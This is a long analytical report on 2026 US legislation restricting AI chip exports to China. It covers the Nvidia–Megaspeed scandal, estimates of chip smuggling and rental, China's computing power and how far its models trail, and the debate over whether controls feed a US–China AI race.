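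David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, shared a post that called the bill an attack on the president's authority and commented, "Correct." Mast told Sacks that he was free to advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but that his own advice was not to.

The committee still approved the bill on 21 January by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. This vote is stronger evidence of support for the measure than the Senate's vote for the GAIN AI Act, because the members were voting on a chip bill alone. But committee members risk little by voting for a bill if they expect party leaders or the president to stop it later.

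### The version that reached the final talks

By December the AI Overwatch Act had changed, and Eastland reports that it would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If Trump signed the defence bill at the end of December 2026, an 18-month ban would last until about the end of June 2028, almost seven months before his term ends.

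Lau and colleagues, writing three days earlier, describe an updated version as a permanent ban. The text may have changed in between, or the descriptions could both be right if the ban is permanent but the Commerce Department can adjust the performance limits after 18 months. The January version worked somewhat like this, locking its limits for at least 24 months after the administration submitted its AI strategy.

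A Blackwell ban would make little difference at first, since Trump has repeatedly said he opposes selling those chips to China. It would mainly stop him, or his successor if the ban lasts, from allowing the sales without Congress. Campaigners had no such protection when BIS loosened the rule on the H200.

The Act also took up the problem of Chinese companies renting chips abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, still stalled in the Senate, would allow but not require the Commerce Department to regulate this. In November Mast said the White House had added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Eastland describes the provisions as aimed at preventing Chinese AI companies from renting advanced chips abroad and says Republican senator Dave McCormick backed them.

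The administration had also taken a first step itself with the BIS rule of 16 November. The rule took effect immediately, and BIS could withdraw it just as quickly. Companies had about 60 days to comment.

### What the Match Act would ask of allies

The Match Act covers the machines China needs to make its own chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, over matching American limits on chipmaking equipment. After the negotiating period, the administration would have to apply American controls to companies in those countries. The main companies affected would be Tokyo Electron and ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

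The October 2022 rule had let Dutch and Japanese engineers keep servicing advanced Chinese factories. An earlier draft of the Match Act would have banned ASML and similar companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. The December version would partly close the gap by allowing this servicing only with American permission.

With that change, the sponsors weakened one of the bill's strongest provisions by an amount that depends on the Commerce Department, which approved nearly 880,000 chips for China. The result will be close to the original ban if the department refuses nearly all requests, but Chinese factories will be able to keep their machines running much as before if it approves most of them.

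The Match Act is meant to support the other two bills by making it harder for Huawei to replace the Nvidia chips that China can't buy. It could also seriously damage US relations with the Dutch and Japanese governments, which may not like the US government deciding their companies' sales.

| Bill | Leading sponsors | Main requirement in the December version |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Mast in the House; Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren in the Senate | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months, with limits on remote access |
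| Chip Security Act | Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster in the House | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Pete Ricketts in the Senate | Talks with allies on chipmaking tools, followed by American controls on their companies |

Beijing has denounced all three bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons.

### Into the defence bill

The Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act was introduced on 30 April with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026). By then supporters were running out of time to pass separate bills before the election, and the defence bill again looked like the best way to pass the measures.

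The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill on 4 June, after arguments over the Iran war and other subjects, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). At the end of June, Mast and Huizenga offered the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act as amendments to the bill. The full House passed its defence bill on 22 July. That version authorised roughly $1.15 trillion in spending and included a bill on voter eligibility, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), so the negotiators had many issues to settle besides chips.

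Senators added the AI Overwatch Act to their own defence bill in July, and by early November the Senate version contained all three measures. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October, using the Senate text that the Armed Services Committee had approved. Jeffries referred to the Senate version when he said he wanted the chip provisions in the final bill.

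Nvidia and AMD tried to stop this in September. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* cites a Politico report that they wanted the Trump administration to press Congress to drop chip restrictions. Their main target was the AI Overwatch Act, but they also wanted changes to the Chip Security Act. The same article describes them as seeking changes to the provisions "rather than a broader rollback", so they may have hoped to remove some parts and accept others.

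The companies argued that broad restrictions would encourage China to develop its own chips faster and reduce American access to the Chinese market. Industry officials also said some of the requirements would be hard to carry out. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had sat at Trump's table at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Huang was due back at the White House for a meeting on AI with Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson.

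Much the same approach had worked against the GAIN AI Act in 2025. The companies still had some conservative support in November. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), on the conservative site Townhall, called for a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

### What the safety groups did

Safety groups supported the bills throughout the year, usually alongside organisations that wanted them for other reasons. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* names three supporters, which it wrongly calls "industry groups": ARI, American Compass and FDD Action, the advocacy arm of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

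FDD Action (2026) gave two main reasons for its endorsement: American companies should not have to wait for chips behind customers in hostile countries, and Congress should review sales of advanced chips as it reviews arms sales. The first reason came almost unchanged from the campaign for the GAIN AI Act.

In April, ARI wrote a letter about the copying of American AI models, which helps Chinese developers partly make up for a chip shortage. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the Chip Security Act.

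The Alliance for Secure AI was still cautious on 3 December. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* that there was up to a 65 percent chance of at least a couple of the measures passing. He expected a compromise. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution was more confident. He thought Trump would sign almost anything in the defence bill to get the military spending and money for the Iran war.

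The campaigns' most quotable line came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who compared selling the chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison exaggerates, since chips are not weapons and have many harmless uses, but it reflects his belief that anyone with enough computing power will soon be able to build systems of great military importance.

In February, Anthropic also announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and that Brad Carson of ARI helped to found. This was about four times what Nvidia had spent on federal lobbying in 2025. But Anthropic mentioned export controls on AI chips as only one of several causes, along with transparency rules for AI developers and opposition to weakening state AI laws, so the whole gift shouldn't be counted as spending on chip policy.

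The election result also doesn't show whether voters wanted chip controls. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. But a voter who is angry about a data centre near their home may have no opinion on Nvidia's sales to Alibaba.

### The scandal and the hearings

The scandal began with a New York Times story on 29 October about Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. According to the story, US intelligence officials believed that she was an asset of Chinese intelligence and was close to Jensen Huang. On 8 November he acknowledged an affair with her, and he resigned four days later. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang has said that he did not believe she was a spy and did not share sensitive company information with her. No investigator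 has publicly found that he knowingly helped Chinese intelligence.

Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and US authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether it had smuggled some of them to China. The Times reported that Commerce Department agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the department then handed it to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November, the day Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List.

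The two House committees questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Mast said afterwards that the phrases he heard most often were "I do not recall" and "I don't know." Teter testified the next day, and lawmakers said he contradicted Huang. Mast thought Nvidia probably still had the controls of a video game chip company, according to KIOS.

At a public Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a long supply chain, saying the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had obeyed the law and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips, though Nvidia was still investigating.

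Warren tried to turn attention from the affair to policy. She told the committee that the main questions were how Huang had increased Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

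Banks asked Huang about the GAIN AI Act after Huang said that American companies should get the best chips. Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his bill, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not know the bill's details. He also could not remember calling it "detrimental" to the United States, which he had done in front of reporters a year earlier.

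Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, had agreed before it began to include all three chip bills in the defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Huang's public testimony therefore came too late to persuade him, but the reports about Megaspeed and the private sessions earlier that week may have done so.

### How much outside events mattered

The campaigners had done a lot of work before the scandal. Mast's committee had approved the AI Overwatch Act nine months earlier, and senators had put it in the defence bill by July. If supporters had started when the Times published its story, they would have had only five weeks to draft bills, find sponsors and negotiate with the White House.

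But the GAIN AI Act had also reached the final talks and failed there, so getting into the Senate's defence bill was not enough by itself. The chip companies were asking the White House for help again in September 2026, so something must have been different this time.

The scandal is the obvious explanation. Saif Khan, who had worked on the 2022 controls and now runs the Center for Technology & Statecraft, called it "an accelerant" in the Hindustan Times. Ricketts said it had given supporters more momentum. The scandal also weakened the person best placed to lobby Trump against the bills.

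The November rule on data centres abroad gives slightly better evidence, because a version of it already existed. Nvidia had said in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard. The proposal then stalled for months, while Lutnick resisted measures that might anger China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials revived it in November, and BIS released it 18 days after the Times story. Oracle also cancelled a $7 billion deal to rent computing power in Southeast Asia to Tencent after administration officials raised concerns.

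But the midterm election also fell within those 18 days. Democrats won both chambers and promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's chip policy. If Trump had removed the bills from the defence package, he would have faced similar ones from a hostile Congress in January, perhaps with fewer concessions. Officials therefore had a reason to accept a compromise even without the scandal. A senior Democratic staff member expected colleagues who might not have been hawkish before to become so. This makes it even harder to separate the effects of the election from those of the scandal.

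The bills had also become easier for the White House to accept. The chip ban covered products that Trump already opposed selling to China, the limits on remote access included the administration's own additions, and the Match Act no longer banned all servicing. These changes took months of ordinary negotiation, which suggests that outside events don't fully explain what happened.

Probably, campaigners and their allies in Congress decided which measures were available, and the scandal and the election made it much harder for the White House to remove them. It is less clear how much of the campaigners' influence came from the safety groups. Researchers at CNAS and IAPS contributed a lot to the idea of checking chips' locations, and the Match Act could equally be seen as part of a longer effort by China hawks that began with Huawei and SMIC.

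Bills about the safety of American AI models had made less progress. In late November Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act, according to Politico. Her new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, along with disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

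## How well the controls have held, and what they have done to Chinese AI

Supporters of the 2026 chip bills say that smugglers are undermining the controls and that China would be a stronger rival if it could buy chips freely. Nvidia has answered that the known smuggling is tiny and that the controls mostly help Huawei. Much of the evidence consists of estimates with very wide margins of error. On balance, it suggests that many chips have got past the controls but that Chinese developers are still short of them.

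### How many chips smugglers have moved

The usual figure for AI chips smuggled in 2024 is 140,000. It comes from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote in collaboration with IAPS. Fist signed ARI's letter against H20 sales the month after it was published, so the figure comes from people close to the campaign.

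The estimate is the median result of a simulation by Grunewald and Fist, who modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, order large numbers of chips and re-export some of them. Grunewald and Fist ran the simulation many times with different combinations of values for the unknowns, such as the number of these cloud companies and the size of their orders. The results ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. In the median result, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, but the range was 1 to 40 percent.

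Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Together the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy, and sellers have reasons to exaggerate. CNAS (2023) had guessed in October that smugglers would move only hundreds of chips that year, or perhaps the low thousands.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a later estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts stronger chips for more. Epoch, a research group that measures trends in AI, combined two methods. The first adds up publicly alleged smuggling cases, discounts them for allegations that may be false, and scales up for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gives about 700,000.

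| Estimate | Period | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

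These estimates roughly agree, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch's black-market calculation borrows from the CNAS model.

The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Assuming that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the true total is about 190,000 if investigators and journalists catch 80 percent of smuggling, and 1.5 million if they catch 10 percent. Epoch's middle guess is that they catch 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

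The Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in the three months after Washington tightened the controls in April 2025. The estimate drew on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). Epoch converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, more than half of them B200s from the Blackwell line. The estimate is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it covers a period when the H20 ban had pushed buyers towards the black market, so multiplying it by four would not give a reliable annual figure.

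The publicly alleged cases of diversion alone come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. That does not fit Nvidia's claim that known diversion is tiny next to China's existing computing power. Many of the allegations are unproven, but the share would still not be tiny if half of them were false.

Dario Amodei's view in January 2025 that smugglers could hide a trade worth $1 billion but not one worth $10 billion also looks doubtful. In the largest case Epoch lists, each H100-equivalent cost about $18,000. At that price, Epoch's central estimate of smuggling comes to about $12 billion over two years. Investigators did find parts of that trade, but usually after the chips had gone.

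How much a leak matters depends on what the controls are for. A company training a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips, and smuggling on that scale is hard to sustain, but a weapons laboratory may need only a few hundred. C4ADS (2024), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents for The New York Times and identified 12 state-affiliated bodies that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after October 2022. The controls can therefore fail at their official purpose, which was mostly military, while still slowing China's AI companies.

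### The prosecutions and Megaspeed

Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. The larger involves employees of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth arrived, in April and May 2025, but Epoch infers from other passages that at least half of the total did.

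In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments said they had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that police had recently arrested a Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. More prosecutions could reflect either more smuggling or better policing. CNAS estimated that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, at a time when BIS had $55 million a year for all its export enforcement.

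The other large case is Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the Huang scandal. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, it began in 2023 as the offshore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Shilov's summary of the New York Times investigation says that Megaspeed spent $2 billion on chips, which it allegedly either re-exported to China or made available to Chinese companies in other ways. Some accounts go further and say that it moved $2 billion worth of chips into China.

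The best public evidence of diversion is a gap in Megaspeed's inventory. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had found servers holding only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not check. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion.

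The timeline is awkward for both Nvidia and the government. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive, according to *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. But The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

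### Chips rented in Southeast Asia

Megaspeed also rented chips to Chinese companies, which US rules generally allowed until November 2026. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in 2024 and is its largest customer. So Alibaba may have been using many of Megaspeed's chips even if they are all where they should be.

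Epoch's smuggling estimates leave out rented chips, and the Institute for Progress's figure of a quarter of China's AI computing capacity is only a projection. But the reaction to the new BIS rule on remote access suggests that the rental trade is large. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Some of that would come from outside China, since the rule also makes it harder for other customers in Southeast Asia to buy chips. Nvidia expects no loss, because it has a backlog of buyers elsewhere (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

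Whether renting counts as a failure of the controls is partly a matter of judgement. A Chinese developer can train the same model on a chip in Johor as on one in Shenzhen. But the American government can end a rental, as it tried to do in November, while it can't recall a chip already in China. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, writing for CNAS, have argued that the United States should rent chips to China instead of selling them.

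### How negligible sales became $2.4 billion

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia and the government both described the company's sales of data centre chips to China as close to nothing. On 17 November, Nvidia reported that it had sold $2.4 billion worth there in one quarter. The statements are compatible because they cover different months and compare the sales with different things.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). The $2.4 billion in sales came later, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips, and Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200 (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in* (2026)). Nvidia had already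 stopped shipping by the time it reported the sales, and it gave no reason.

The sum was also small for Nvidia, about 2.2 percent of its data centre revenue, up from less than 1 percent the quarter before (Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*). It was more significant for China. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, equivalent to about 5 percent of all the AI computing power Epoch's figures imply China had at the end of 2025.

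But many of these chips may not be running yet. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At $25,000 apiece, the Hong Kong stockpile would be worth $15 billion, so Nvidia can't have booked most of it as sales that quarter.

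Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) notes that the 880,000 approvals that caused an outcry in Congress were permissions to sell. Most of the approved chips had not reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing had not let them in. Low sales in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that American controls were working.

Hopper sales are only part of the legal trade. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the controls. Those orders are worth over $35 billion at list prices.

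### How much computing power China has

Epoch estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, making up about a third of the country's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. These figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 9 percent of the worldwide total of about 22 million, not counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress projected that the United States would add ten times as much compute as China in 2026 if smuggling continued at its usual rate.

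Domestic chips made up a modest part of China's supply. The Commerce Department's upper estimate of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025 would equal about 158,000 H100s, because the Ascend 910C has about 79 percent of the H100's processing performance. That is less than the low end of Epoch's range for chips smuggled that year, 189,000 H100-equivalents. But the Commerce Department may have underestimated Huawei's production, and other Chinese companies also make AI chips. For 2026, Khawam's comparison with the H200 quota implies that all Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s.

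CNAS counts chips that TSMC made for Huawei among China's sources of compute in 2024, even though the foreign direct product rule was supposed to have stopped that business in 2020. US authorities were investigating TSMC's role.

Comparisons of processing power also overstate how useful Chinese chips are, because they are harder to use for training. Of the 22 notable models that CNAS could identify as developed entirely in China by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. In December 2025, people familiar with the market told Reuters that no domestic chip could match the H200 for training and that Chinese chips were better suited to inference. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, said that training China's leading models "still relies on Nvidia cards" (Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025)). CNA's November 2026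 report still described the H200 as having capabilities that Chinese chips had not matched.

Prices are another, fairly recent sign of shortage. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to explain if chips were scarce there. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. Growing demand for AI and Beijing's own limits on imports also pushed the price up, so the controls don't account for the whole increase.

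Nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without controls, but the licence applications are probably the closest thing to a measurement. By May 2026, Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell more than 3.4 million H200-class chips to Chinese companies, about 1.7 times China's entire stock at the end of 2025, and BIS had approved about a quarter of them. Alibaba alone wanted roughly 950,000 and got permission for 75,000. Companies that expect rationing may ask for more than they need, and Beijing might have blocked many of these purchases anyway. Even so, American licensing probably reduced China's supply.

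### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models are not far behind the leading ones, even if China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Most of the leading open models are Chinese. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

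The gap is so small partly because large differences in compute produce small differences in time. At the growth rates in the earlier lead-time calculation, a developer with two-fifths of its rival's effective compute would lag by four months, and one with one-fifth would lag by seven. Those ratios are close to Parrack's estimate of a 3.5-fold difference between one leading company and another, which is a fairer comparison here than the national totals.

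Chinese developers can also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models. They can put most of their chips into one good model, which leaves few for experiments or serving customers. A benchmark measures only the finished model. Two countries with equally good models could differ tenfold in how many people or AI agents can use them at once, and that difference may matter more as companies hand more work to AI.

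These comparisons can mislead. A developer that keeps its best model private for several months will look less advanced than it is, and some models do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use. Epoch's figure compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, so it could overstate the Chinese lag if a Chinese company has a stronger unreleased model.

A four-month gap can't settle whether the controls have worked. Opponents can say it shows they have failed, and supporters can say there would be no gap without them. Comparing the years before and after the October 2022 rule doesn't help much either, because ChatGPT came out the next month and set off a rush of spending on AI in both countries.

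### DeepSeek as evidence for both sides

DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024 and reported that the final training run used 2,048 H800s and cost about $5.6 million. Many people took this as proof that clever engineers could get around the controls. If a company can build a model near the frontier with 2,048 weakened chips, denying it better ones may only push it to use chips more efficiently.

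The $5.6 million figure for V3 left out earlier research and experiments, and DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips in total. It could also legally buy H800s until BIS restricted them in October 2023. V3 is therefore better evidence that the original rule was too loose than that a strict rule would fail.

Amodei argued at the time that V3 roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, as he guessed, a developer would expect to pay between a half and a third as much after that delay without doing anything unusual. He has a commercial interest in playing down a competitor, but V3's engineering could be excellent and its low cost could still partly reflect the general trend. He also argues that companies put the savings from efficiency into better models, and if so, efficiency does not make chips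 less useful.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, seemed to agree, saying in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. Supporters of the controls often quote this, and it is good evidence because he had no obvious reason to help their case. It shows that the controls caused DeepSeek trouble, but not how long they delayed it. The company's failed attempt in 2025 to train its next model on Huawei's chips is further evidence of that trouble.

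DeepSeek's later models may be better evidence of leaks in the controls than of what a developer can do without good chips. US officials have claimed that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, trained on Blackwell chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that they were trained on Blackwells. If the method is sound, those models are not examples of success on weak hardware. However, the patterns can't show where the chips were, and a Chinese company could have rented Blackwells in Malaysia without breaking American law.

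### Whether the controls helped Huawei

Jensen Huang has made the opposite case for years. In May 2025 he said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad" (PC Gamer, *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market*). He also called the controls a "failure" that had fuelled Huawei's rise (Hawkins, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, 2025). In December 2026 he still warned that the controls could give Huawei a protected market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Chinese experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times expected American pressure to speed up the move to domestic chips (*US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, 2026). Nvidia and Beijing would both benefit if Washington believed this argument, but it may still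 be right.

China's drive for self-sufficiency predates the controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan made domestic chips a priority a year later. The fund had about 139 billion yuan in its first round, about 204 billion in its second in 2019 (47 percent more), and about 344 billion in its third in 2024 (69 percent more). The larger increase after the 2022 rule would fit a modest acceleration, but Washington had already cut off Huawei by the third round, and the AI boom was another reason to spend more.

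The controls probably changed Chinese companies' behaviour more than their government's. Before 2022, Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to put up with unfinished Huawei chips when they could buy better ones from Nvidia. Afterwards, they had to consider that their supply of Nvidia chips might end at any time. Huawei needs such customers because they fund its next chip and find the faults in its software.

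Events in 2026 partly tested Huang's argument. Washington offered to sell the H200, but Beijing held most of the chips in Hong Kong. Beijing reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 for training and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference. Allowing American sales therefore did not end Huawei's protection, because Beijing was protecting it too. But Beijing may have refused the chips because it had learned from four years of American restrictions not to depend on them, and it might have been more willing to accept them if the United States had never imposed any restrictions.

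Huawei's small output also weakens Huang's argument, as it did in the dispute over the H20. After the April 2025 ban, Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in one quarter, or around 650,000 H20s at the price of the early 2025 orders. Each H20 was much weaker than Huawei's best chips, but together they had more than double the processing power of all the chips Huawei could make in a quarter, based on the Commerce Department's estimate. For much of that processing power, buyers had to wait or turn to smugglers and foreign data centres.

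Huawei's output is limited largely by access to chipmaking machines, which the United States and its allies restrict separately. As long as those restrictions hold, chip controls give Huawei more customers than it can supply. If Chinese factories learn to make competitive chips in large numbers, sales to those customers will fund the factories' expansion, and Huang's warning will look much stronger than it did in 2026.

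## Do these campaigns feed a race with China?

Nvidia's complaint is that chip controls build up a competitor. A different complaint comes from people who share the safety groups' fears about advanced AI. They think campaigning for the controls makes a dangerous race between the United States and China more likely. Their charge combines four claims:

- Controls signal hostility and destroy the trust that a safety agreement would need.
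- Safety groups that talk about a Chinese threat strengthen a story that AI companies use against regulation at home.
- Controls leave China with less to gain from restraint.
- American developers spend a protected lead on going faster.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. They all depend partly on whether China is already racing, because it would be hard to blame campaigners for starting a race that was under way before their campaigns began.

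### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, has worried about talk of an AI race for years. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered how such language might encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, writing that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this passage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly describes the real race to AGI as one mostly among American companies.

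Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors then wrote *When the Chips are Down* (2026), about how technology companies have used the story of a race with China to seek military contracts, lighter regulation and the export policies they prefer. One co-author turned that research into the Transformer article on Silicon Valley and the AI race, and another edits Transformer. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and also supports the centre where the writer works. Open Philanthropy funded CSET too, so the source of funding doesn't explain why the two sides disagree.

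Most of the evidence in Transformer concerns what the Chinese government has published and done. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, is mainly about spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. On AGI, the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI can also be translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds much less like the end point of a race.

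The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. Zhipu AI is one of several Chinese developers whose leaders say they want AGI, but it had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

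There is some evidence that the race exists regardless of what advocates say. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master high-end chips, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In the same speech he warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

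These views conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different races. China clearly competes with the United States in chips, weapons and the commercial use of AI. There is much less public evidence that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence first. A secret programme is possible, but one on the American scale would need a great many chips.

China's restraint may be partly a result of the export controls, which complicates the critics' argument. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less money. Chinese companies had applied for more than 3.4 million H200-class chips by May 2026, which suggests that at least some of them would have built much larger systems if Washington had let them.

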